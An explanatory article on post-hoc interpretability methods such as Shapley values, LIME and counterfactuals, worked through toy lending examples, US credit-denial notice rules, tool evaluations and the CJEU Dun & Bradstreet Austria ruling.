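# Using post-hoc interpretability methods to explain a deployed model's decisions to its users

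## How a model's decision is turned into an explanation for its user

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output that a separate procedure produces after the model is trained. For example, a bank's model refuses a loan, and the applicant gets a letter with the main reasons. Or a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to deteriorate, and the clinician on duty sees a short list of measurements beside the alert. In both cases, a second program works out the explanation, using settings that someone at the bank, the hospital or a software vendor chose.

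The loan applicant is an affected person, someone the model helps to make a decision about. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) list three things such a person may want from an explanation, which are to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result next time. These aims can require different explanations. An applicant whose file contains somebody else's unpaid debt needs to hear about the debt to contest the decision, even if a higher income would also have secured the loan.

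The clinician is an operator, a user who acts on the model's output. She must judge whether this alert about her patient deserves a response. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the explanation misdescribes the model, she may come to rely on the model for the wrong reasons. The scoping review *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (2026) reports that hospital staff want explanations that are clear, actionable and relevant to the patient, mainly so that they can validate a prediction and decide what to do.

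Some earlier systems could be explained without a second program. MYCIN, a 1970s system for diagnosing infections, used rules that people had written, so its programmers could show a doctor the rule behind a conclusion. A trained neural network has only numbers in place of such rules. Even the small network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' first-year grades had 941 weights.

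### From score to message

Turning a model's score into an explanation involves several decisions. A developer first picks a method, which determines what kind of statement the user will get. Most methods also need a reference input, or a set of them, to compare the case with. A program then runs the model on altered versions of the case and turns the results into scores. Finally, someone cuts these scores down to the few a reader can take in, and they are presented as words or a picture.

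In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for explaining credit denials. The lender groups related fields into factors that a customer would recognise, compares the applicant with an approved profile, computes each factor's contribution and reports the largest few.

The contributions in that procedure are a local attribution. An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to an output, and a local attribution does this for a single case. A feature that matters a great deal across all applicants may have played no part in a particular refusal.

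A toy example shows how much depends on the choices. A lender's model uses three yes/no features, A, B and C, each a mark against the applicant. It computes the score 3AB + C, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 2. The applicant has all three features and scores 4. The reference is a person with none, who scores 0. A and B add three points together but nothing separately, and C adds one point regardless of A and B.

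The product AB makes the score hard to explain. If the score were a plain sum such as A + B + C, all the attribution methods described below would give the same number for any given feature. Nair and colleagues likewise observe that a credit denial is straightforward to explain when the model is additive, but not when features interact.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players wins together. When it is applied to a model, the features are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's score and the reference's score. The calculation starts from the reference and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the score. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from switching it, taken over every possible order.

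Three features have six orders. Switching on A adds three points when B is already on, which happens in half the orders, and adds nothing in the other half, so A's average is 1.5. B's is 1.5 by the same reasoning. C adds one point in every order. In general, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

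Here *F* is the set of all features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. For A, the sets without B contribute nothing. The set containing only B contributes 3 × 1/6, and the set of B and C contributes 3 × 1/3, so the total is again 1.5.

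The three values add up to 4, the whole gap between applicant and reference, and this property is a large part of the method's appeal. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought six existing methods under one description and showed that, among attributions of this additive form, only Shapley values have three properties together: the scores account exactly for the output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same. They called their version SHAP, now the best-known family of tools for computing Shapley values. Standard SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, whereas the toy lender starts from a single person.

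The proof does not specify that starting point. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with a different approved customer, who has A but neither B nor C and also scores 0. The Shapley values are now 0 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. They still add up to 4, and neither the model nor the applicant has changed, but A, which was tied for the highest value, now gets no credit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a similar two-feature example in which changing the reference moves all the credit onto one feature. They argue that both answers are valid, for different comparisons. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that scores that add up perfectly do not show that the reference was appropriate, so lenders have to justify that choice separately.

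### Local surrogates

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the deployed one, either near a single input or overall. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known local version, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). In its main illustration, a model predicts flu, and a doctor sees sneezing and headache listed for the prediction and the absence of fatigue listed against it. She can compare the list with what she knows about flu.

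To get such a list, LIME's user generates altered copies of the case with some of its parts missing, runs the deployed model on each copy, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of the formula are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues write the choice of formula as

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

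where *f* is the deployed model, *g* a candidate from a family *G* of simple models, and π the weight that each copy gets for its closeness to the case *x*. The term *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* on the weighted copies. The last term is a penalty for complexity. In their work on text it was a hard cap of *K* words, so that the decision about how much to show a reader sits inside the calculation itself.

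The toy lender's three features allow only eight different applications, so we can fit a linear formula to all of them. If all eight count equally, the best formula is −0.75 + 1.5A + 1.5B + C. Its coefficients match the Shapley values only by coincidence. If the three points had required all three marks, with a score of 3ABC, each feature would have had a Shapley value of 1 but a coefficient of 0.75. The formula is also a mediocre approximation. It differs from the true score by 0.75 on all eight applications, although it puts each one on the correct side of the refusal line.

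Fitting the formula only to the applicant and the three applications one change away gives −3 + 3A + 3B + C. This matches the model exactly in those four cases but is badly wrong further out, giving the reference a score of −3 where the model gives 0. The coefficients of A, B and C add up to 7 because the three points that A and B produce together are counted once under each.

Other weightings give results in between. If an application's weight halves with every mark removed, the coefficients are 2, 2 and 1. The contribution of A can therefore range from 1.5 to 3 depending on how wide a neighbourhood the developer chose, and a denial letter is unlikely to mention that width. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME because its weights were chosen by rule of thumb and do not in general yield Shapley values, and they derived a weighting that does. Their weighting is one principled choice, but the narrow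 fit is better for an applicant who wants to know what would happen if a single item in the file were different. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that the surrogate might imitate the model poorly, and they suggested estimating how well it fits and showing the user that estimate too.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues gave the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been offered one with £45,000. They circulated their proposal in 2017 and published it in a law journal in 2018, during a debate over whether European data protection law gave people a right to an explanation. The proposal was attractive partly because a company could give such explanations without disclosing how its model worked, and customers could use them without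 understanding the model.

To find one, a program looks for an altered input *x′* that gets the wanted score *y′* while staying as close as possible to the original *x*:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term moves the search towards the wanted score, and the program raises λ until the result is near enough. The second term is the distance from the real case. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread and adding up the results, which tends to produce answers that alter only a few features. When they instead used plain squared distance on the law school data, and allowed race only its two recorded codes, the search returned a grade average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7.

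Removing A or B alone lowers the toy applicant's score from 4 to 1, and the lender approves. Removing C lowers it only to 3, and the lender still refuses. There are therefore two equally close counterfactuals, and no calculation can determine which to send. If A is an old default and B is a card balance, the applicant can act only on B. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals, partly for this reason.

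They also warn against inferring anything from a feature's absence from an explanation. If the refusal line had been 3 instead of 2, removing C alone would also have reversed the decision. A lender who sent only the sentence about A would then have told the truth but left the applicant thinking that C was harmless. If C recorded something like race, that would be a serious omission.

### Four results, four sentences

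| Procedure | A | B | C | What the applicant might read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, reference with no marks | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | "Compared with a clean record, A and B each account for 1.5 of your 4 points, and C for 1." |
| Linear surrogate, all eight applications equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | "Across all possible applications, A or B adds 1.5 points on average, and C adds 1." |
| Linear surrogate, applicant and nearest three | 3 | 3 | 1 | "Your score would be 3 points lower without A, 3 lower without B, or 1 lower without C." |
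| Counterfactual | approved without it | approved without it | still refused without it | "We would have approved you if A had been absent, or if B had been." |

Every sentence in the table is accurate, but each would lead an applicant to act differently. Clearing A from the record would lower the score from 4 to 1, and the loan would be approved. An applicant who reads the sentence with the Shapley values might instead subtract A's 1.5 from 4, get 2.5, and conclude that clearing A alone isn't enough because the score would still be above 2. Most people would take the 1.5 as a forecast of how far the score would fall, but it is A's average effect over the different orders of switching the features.

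Conversely, C gets a point of credit even though it never affects the decision, since this lender refuses everyone with both A and B and nobody else. C gets this credit because an attribution explains the score, not the decision the applicant cares about.

A heat map shows an attribution over an image's pixels as a coloured overlay. A radiologist sees a bright patch where a loan applicant would see a list. Some methods score the pixels directly, while others score coarse regions inside the network and stretch the result to fit the image.

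An internal feature is a pattern in a network's activity that corresponds to a concept people can name. Once researchers have found and labelled these patterns, a display of internal features lists the concepts that were active while the model produced its output.

### Cutting and wording

Few users see the full set of scores, and the choice of which ones to show can defeat the explanation's purpose. If the weight of C in the toy model is raised so that the score is 3AB + 2C, the applicant scores 5, with Shapley values of 1.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 2 for C. A letter with room for one reason would name C. Yet without C the score is 3 and the refusal stands, whereas without A it is 2 and the lender approves. Shanklin and colleagues construct a credit example with the same structure, in which a two-reason notice omits both of the entries whose correction would have helped the applicant most. They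 argue that the use of Shapley rankings has to be justified in light of what the notice is for, but they do not conclude that the rankings are wrong for this use.

Wording loses information too. A lender who shortens the first three sentences in the table will probably write "the main factors were A and B" in every case, which does not tell the applicant whether fixing one would be enough. Grouping fields into factors loses information in a similar way. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives the example of a group covering revolving credit, such as card debt. A high score for that group could mean that the customer uses too much of the available credit, has a large balance or has a low limit.

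The operators in the scoping review, who were hospital staff, liked features in groups, ordered by their contribution to the risk, and simple charts they could read at a glance. They preferred risks as whole-number percentages and found decimals and negative values confusing. Raw attributions are largely decimals and negative values, so a designer has to convert them into a simpler form before ward staff can use them.

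*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) reports an interview-based evaluation in which cardiovascular professionals favoured SHAP bar charts as the default explanation because they were quick to read. They found counterfactuals too slow for routine work but wanted them available on request for predictions that looked doubtful or carried high stakes. They found anchors, which are simple threshold rules, clear but narrow enough to give a false sense of understanding. These preferences are not evidence that the charts lead clinicians to better decisions.

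### Is it true, does it convince, does it help?

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people, whether or not it is true of the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats these as two of three complementary dimensions. The third is utility, which is how well the explanation helps readers achieve their goals, such as making a more accurate decision.

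Checking an attribution's fidelity is difficult because the attribution can be true on one reading and false on another. For example, "A contributed 1.5" may be correct as an average over the orders in which features are added, yet fail to predict how the output changes when A is removed. Shanklin and colleagues argue that one can test an explanation's accuracy only after settling what it asserts, and that the formal measures in use disagree largely because they are based on different answers to that question. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that, for sufficiently complex models, even a perfectly accurate explanation of one case may reveal nothing about how the model treats others.

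An explanation's plausibility is a poor guide to its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, since if they already understood the model they would not need one. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has little to do with the model's actual reasoning, and suggest that this may be the worst case. Experiments in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) give this concern some support. Changes to training that made a model's explanations more plausible did not improve their measured fidelity as consistently.

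Expertise only partly protects people from misreading or overtrusting explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or an interpretable type of model with its own charts, and then surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with standard tutorials. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even when the researchers had swapped in manipulated, nonsensical explanations, though more experienced participants did so less. A loan applicant, by contrast, has no tutorial and usually sees a single explanation once.

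People also interpret explanations using what they already know. In a pilot study with housing data for *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023), participants interpreted labels such as "crime rate" using their existing beliefs about crime and house prices, and paid less attention to the explanation. The researchers renamed the features F1 to F5 and started again. The main study had 46 participants, all with technical backgrounds. Those who saw SHAP explanations understood them significantly less well when the case was close to the model's decision boundary, as it would be for an applicant who narrowly missed approval. Adding counterfactual examples and examples of the model's mistakes made participants better at predicting what the model would do.

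A user who can predict a model's output may still not use it well. An explanation is useful to an operator if it improves their decisions, and in particular if it reduces over-reliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is wrong. It is useful to a person affected by the decision if it helps them find an error in their file, win an appeal or get the loan next time.

An explanation can also be useful without being at all faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model had used.

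## Reasons given on credit denial notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to give accurate reasons in a letter refusing credit. The lender cannot use an inaccurate explanation, even if it helps the reader. Lenders already use machine-learning models to decide applications from hundreds of thousands of consumers and small businesses every week, according to *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview by FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies financial technology. For many of these models, lenders can find the reasons for a decision only with a post-hoc method.

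### What the notice has to contain

Amendments to the Act in 1976 created the duty to give reasons. It applies when a lender refuses credit, worsens the terms of an existing account or declines to raise a credit limit, all of which the law calls adverse actions. The lender must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes for the duty in the legislative history: to discourage lenders from discriminating, and to help applicants correct mistakes in their records or improve their chances next time.

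Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) official interpretation of the regulation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender decides how many reasons to give, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that uses a credit-scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it must name every factor that was a principal reason.

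However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) points out that the lender need not even state whether the applicant's value was too high or too low. The regulation's list of sample reasons includes entries as brief as "length of residence".

The law does not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, but the official interpretation gives two examples. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score, or those furthest below the average for all applicants. Both methods are easy to apply to a traditional scorecard, which assigns points to each factor separately. A model in which factors interact does not, so the lender needs a procedure for dividing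 the total score among the factors.

The CFPB addressed this situation in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that the duty to give specific and accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. It also reminded lenders that if they explain a model by approximating it, they must "validate the accuracy" of the approximation, but it did not specify how. Circular 2023-03, on the proper use of the sample forms, relied on the same duty (Justia, 2024). The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

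The duty is still in force. A later final rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), appeared in April and took effect on 21 July. It changed the provisions on disparate impact (neutral-looking policies that fall harder on a protected group), discouraging applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes. As Shanklin and colleagues note, it left the notice requirements and the ban on intentional discrimination in place, and the official interpretation on accurate reasons still stands.

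The regulation still covers some of what the second circular said. Its appendix of sample forms, in the Federal Reserve version reproduced by CustomsMobile, states that checking a reason on the form is not enough if the lender actually used a different factor. Now that the circular is gone, the more significant loss is its reminder that a lender can hardly know its reasons are accurate without validating the tool that produced them.

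### Dividing the gap between two applicants

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo developed one of the few procedures that a lender has described in detail, and the bank later sought a patent for it. The procedure assumes a model that predicts the probability *p* that an applicant will default, and a lender that refuses anyone for whom *p* is above a cut-off. The calculations use the log-odds of default, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because lenders usually fit such models on that scale.

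The lender first picks an approved reference, real or constructed, and then splits the difference between its log-odds and the applicant's among the features. With two features that may interact, Nair and colleagues measure the effect of the first feature twice, once with the second at the declined applicant's value and once with it at the reference's value, and take the average:

$$E_1=\tfrac12\Bigl\{\bigl[f(x_1^D,x_2^D)-f(x_1^A,x_2^D)\bigr]+\bigl[f(x_1^D,x_2^A)-f(x_1^A,x_2^A)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

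Here *f* is the log-odds, *D* marks the declined applicant's values, and *A* marks the approved reference's values. The formula for the second feature swaps the roles of the two features. The two contributions add up to the whole gap in log-odds between the applicant and the reference, and computing them takes four runs of the model, one for each combination of values.

Extending the same averaging to any number of features gives the Shapley value with a single reference, called Baseline Shapley. The number of model runs doubles with each added feature, so ten features need 1,024. Nair and colleagues consider about 20 features manageable. They prefer Baseline Shapley to LIME because a linear formula fitted around the declined applicant may be badly wrong at an approved reference some distance away.

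Most of these runs use invented applicants, who have some values from the declined applicant and some from the reference. When features are closely related, this mixing can produce combinations that are absent from the training data and that the model may score unreliably, such as several accounts two months overdue but no overdue debt. Nair and colleagues therefore group strongly correlated features and switch all the features in a group together. The lender then ranks the groups and names the largest contributors in the notice.

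They demonstrated the method on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features whose distributions came from credit bureau records. Their model was a neural network constrained so that, for example, more missed payments could never lower the predicted risk. The cut-off was a default probability of 25 per cent. For the reference profile, they took the 75th percentile of every feature, after flipping the sign of credit age so that higher values meant a shorter history. This profile had a default probability of 1.6 per cent.

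One declined applicant had a probability of 29.4 per cent, which differed from the reference by 3.24 in log-odds. The length of the applicant's credit history contributed 1.93 of this, or about 59 per cent, and recent credit inquiries (lenders' requests to see the file) contributed 1.17, or 36 per cent. Balances and utilisation (the share of available credit in use) made up the rest. The notice would therefore name length of credit history and recent inquiries.

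A second applicant had a probability of 85.8 per cent. Without grouping, three measures of late payment contributed 1.85, 1.71 and 0.98, and credit age contributed 1.57, so a notice with four reasons would have listed late payments three times. With grouping, the late-payment measures together contributed 4.48 of a total gap of 5.91, and credit age came second with 1.79. Balances counted slightly in this applicant's favour.

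Nair and colleagues also argue that some models cannot produce sensible reasons, whatever explanation method the lender uses. If a longer credit history sometimes raises the predicted risk, the lender may have to give a reason that contradicts ordinary expectations. If a model's scores change in steps, two nearly identical applicants on either side of a step can receive quite different scores. Widely used models that combine many decision trees have such steps, although the steps are often small.

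### The choice of comparison group

The two contributions in the first example explain why the applicant scored worse than an excellent customer, although a score much worse than that customer's would have been enough for approval. On the log-odds scale, the applicant is at −0.88, the cut-off is −1.10 and the excellent customer, used as the reference, is at −4.12. The applicant missed approval by 0.22, but the procedure divides up the 3.24 gap between the applicant and the reference.

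The procedure works with any approved reference, and Nair and colleagues discuss several. They report that lenders commonly choose a profile with very favourable values, although a percentile such as the median is arguably more reasonable. The most useful reference for the applicant would be the nearest point on the approval boundary, because it shows the smallest change sufficient for approval. But the lender knows that boundary only approximately, and using a different reference for each applicant could be awkward to justify to customers.

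Shanklin and colleagues think the law's purposes favour a reference near the boundary, because a denial notice explains why someone was refused instead of approved and should show them where they fell short. One of the two examples in the official interpretation, the comparison with people at or just above the passing score, also supports this. This is a good argument against the 75th-percentile profile, but the lender still has to choose which people near the boundary to use.

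That remaining choice can change the main reason for a refusal. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Agus Sudjianto, who also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper, and Denis Burakov simulated credit records with six groups of features and trained a model built from many small decision trees. They set the cut-off to refuse the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants. They then compared each declined applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, and averaged the contributions over the 50.

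One method compared the applicant with 50 people drawn at random from the narrow band below the cut-off. The other used the 50 people in that band whom the model's trees most often sorted into the same final groups as the applicant, so that the comparison was with people the model treated as similar.

One applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53 per cent of a card limit of about $31,000. This applicant's results were as follows, with contributions in log-odds.

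| | Random near-passing group | Most similar near-passing group |
|---|---|---|
| Group's average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Share of group with a late account | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of file age | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap, including three smaller groups of features | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The model and the applicant are the same in both columns, and the total gap is almost the same. Compared with the random group, the applicant's card use looks ordinary, and late payments are the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group has also paid late, so late payments explain less of the gap, and the applicant's heavier card use becomes the leading reason.

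Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the switch was unusually large, but switches were common. Changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of declined applicants. Because the data were simulated, the researchers could also replace the trained model with the true risk formula while keeping the random group fixed, which changed the leading reason for 7 per cent. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group therefore affected the leading reason far more than the model's errors did.

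Neither column is a mistake. The random group is closer to the comparison in the official interpretation, and it would be odd for a notice to omit a serious default from last month. But the applicant cannot undo the default, and the comparison with the similar group shows that people with comparable payment problems passed while using about half as much credit. A notice that gave both reasons would serve this applicant best. A lender could also abuse the choice of comparison group to keep a reason off its notices, by looking for a group that lowers that reason's rank.

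File age is the second-largest contribution in the random column, so a notice with two reasons would list it with late payments. The applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old. This long history counted against the applicant because the simulation deliberately made new files less risky than old ones when utilisation is high, and the random group had much newer files. Sudjianto and Burakov stress that this does not mean long histories are generally bad. But a lender with such a model could write "length of credit history" without saying whether the history was too long or too short, and almost any reader would assume it was too short.

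### When two factors count only in combination

Even with an agreed reference, a lender has to decide how to rank factors whose effects depend on each other. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

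Nair and colleagues' formula averages credit history's effect when utilisation is high, which is 4, and its effect when utilisation is at the reference's level, which is 0. Credit history therefore contributes 2, and so does utilisation. Late payments and inquiries still contribute 3 and 2.5, so a notice with two reasons names those. Yet correcting either the history or the utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the high utilisation was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

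An alternative is to rank each factor by how much the score would improve if the lender changed that factor alone. This works here, but Shanklin and colleagues show that it can fail badly when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Suppose an applicant has both a short history and high utilisation, and the penalty is 4 for having either or both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking gives both factors zero. The notice would then list only late payments, worth 1.5, and inquiries, worth 1, and omit the largest cause of the refusal. Shapley values again assign 2 each to short history and high utilisation, which puts them at the top.

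This is a substantial point in favour of Shapley values. They also avoid double counting. In the original example, the improvements from correcting each factor alone add up to 13.5, which is more than the whole gap of 9.5. The Shapley contributions add up to 9.5. If "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for the largest shares of the gap, ranking by Shapley value is a sensible way to find them.

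The law does not say that lenders must rank the reasons for a denial by each one's share of the model's score. A notice lists the reasons but not the shares, so whether the shares add up makes no difference to the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave it to the lender to justify the ranking, and they do not propose another rule.

In the example, much of the harm comes from listing only two reasons. A notice with four, which the CFPB's advice allows, would name every factor. A lender could also compute both rankings and add any factor that ranks high in one but is missing from the other. This would catch cases like these two with little extra work, but it would not solve the problem for a model with hundreds of features.

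Listing the factors separately does not show that they interact. FinRegLab gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk when the loan balance is $200,000 than when it is $50,000. A notice could state the combination, which would be more accurate, but some borrowers might then rush to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other debts.

### Testing the tools without a known right answer

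The examples so far are simulations or constructed cases, in which the correct contributions are known or easy to work out. For a complex model trained on real credit files, nobody has a list of the true principal reasons to check a tool against. Blattner and colleagues, a team from FinRegLab and Stanford's business school, devised tests that do not need such a list.

Seven companies that sell explanation tools took part in the wider project, and five of them supplied reasons for refusals. The researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. Every tool had to name the four features that did most to explain each of 3,000 refusals. One of the models had given each refused applicant a default probability above 10 per cent. The models, trained on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017, included a simple logistic regression and two complex models with hundreds of features (a neural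 network and a collection of decision trees).

In one test, the researchers looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named features. If those features accounted for the refusal, the model should usually refuse the matching applicants as well. In another test, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour where possible and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They ran both tests on four randomly chosen features for comparison. They also tried changing features closely correlated with the named ones.

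The table gives average results for the two complex models and for two kinds of tool. The SHAP tools in the table ranked features by how much each one raised the predicted risk.

| | SHAP, risk-raising features | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching applicants whom the model approved | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Change in predicted default probability | −4 points | +1 point | 0 points |
| Refused applicants who passed after the change | 13% | 3% | 2% |

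LIME did little better than chance at finding matching applicants whom the model also refused, and changing the features it named tended to raise the risk slightly. The SHAP tools in the table beat both the random features and the closely correlated ones on every model. On the simple regression model, the gap between the methods was smaller, and LIME did better on the second test. Changing its features lowered the risk by 12 points on average, compared with 7 for SHAP. This makes sense because LIME relies on a linear approximation.

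Two further SHAP tools ranked features by the size of their contribution and ignored its sign, so features that helped the applicant could appear among the reasons for refusal. These tools did worse on the complex models, and with one of the tools, the model approved 24 per cent of the matching applicants. A lender using a respectable SHAP tool could therefore still send out poor notices if the features are sorted this way.

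Blattner and colleagues caution that these tests show that some tools find relevant features and others barely do, but not that the four chosen features are the most important. Matching people on one feature tends to match them on everything correlated with it, so a tool can do well on the first test by naming a feature closely correlated with the one that mattered. The second test is stricter about this, and even the best tools had modest effects on it, partly because four features out of hundreds can change a score only by a limited amount and partly because many of the 3,000 applicants were well above the cut-off.

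The study also could not test how lenders turn features into the reasons given on a notice, such as "too many recent inquiries", because the credit bureau had required the team to hide some feature names from the companies. Lenders often group related features under a general heading. A tool could pass both tests and the lender's grouping could still make the notice vague or misleading.

### How far good tools disagree

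For the complex models, pairs of the SHAP tools that did well in the tests shared an average of only 1.8 of their four reasons, and pairs of LIME tools shared 0.3. Agreement was higher on the regression model, at 2.4 for the same SHAP tools and 1.1 for LIME. Two tools that did well in the tests could therefore give an applicant refused by a complex model lists with fewer than half their reasons in common, and the law would not obviously rule out either list.

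Some of this disagreement is superficial. One tool may list payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late, but a notice would probably use the same words for both. The researchers therefore grouped the features into 14 broader types, such as credit utilisation or severe delinquency, and counted again. The well-performing SHAP tools then shared, on average, 2.25 of four reasons on the complex models. The features they selected also tended to be more closely correlated than random pairs.

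Blattner and colleagues conclude that grouping and correlation resolve most of the disagreement among the better tools. The correlations do suggest that the tools often picked up related information. But an applicant sees only the reasons, and nearly half of each list still differs after grouping, which raises the overlap from 1.8 to 2.25 reasons.

In a second task, which goes beyond what the law requires, the researchers asked companies for a realistic set of changes, preferably no more than four, that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. On average, the proposed changes led to approval for 80 per cent of applicants under the regression model, 36 per cent under the decision-tree model and 27 per cent under the complex neural network.

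Higher success rates on the complex models required very long lists of changes. The most successful tool for the decision-tree model got 98 per cent of applicants approved, but proposed an average of 235 changes to each applicant's record. The best tool for the neural network got 73 per cent approved, with an average of 538 changes. Many of the changes were also unrealistic. Averaged across the tools, a quarter of the changes for the decision-tree model and 43 per cent of those for the neural network were larger than any the researchers had observed over a year in the data.

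Blattner and colleagues do not regard this as an argument against complex models. In practice, a person who pays down a card changes many features of the credit file at once, and predicting the full effect requires causal knowledge that credit data alone cannot provide. The results do show that a list of reasons for a refusal is a poor substitute for advice. For both complex models, the features a company gave as reasons and the features it proposed changing typically overlapped by just one, and for more than a third of applicants they did not overlap at all.

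## The Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria case and explanations for contesting a decision

US law requires lenders to state their reasons for refusing credit. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held on 27 February 2025 that they need an explanation to use that right. The case arose from a dispute over a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

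### A good score and a refusal

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer, identified only as CK, because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells them. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

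Dun & Bradstreet Austria had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. That decision became final, but the company sent her no further information. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused, saying the company had already met its obligations.

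CK then turned to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which saw clear signs of a more serious problem. The information she had received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, yet the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as not creditworthy, even for €10 a month. The statement about equal weights may have been true of some calculation, but apparently not of the one that led to the refusal of her contract. If the company had sent the same statement with a low score, nothing would have looked wrong.

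The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that the company had to disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given CK on each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To let CK check these answers, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Someone with the formula, the inputs and the intervals could recompute her score, and the list would help show whether the company really used that formula.

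### What the Court required

The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, guarantees. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The CJEU read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data to reach the result. It held that the main purpose of this right is to let people exercise their rights under Article 22(3) to have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

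The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail is not enough. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, even if the system is complex. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed for the same law eight years earlier.

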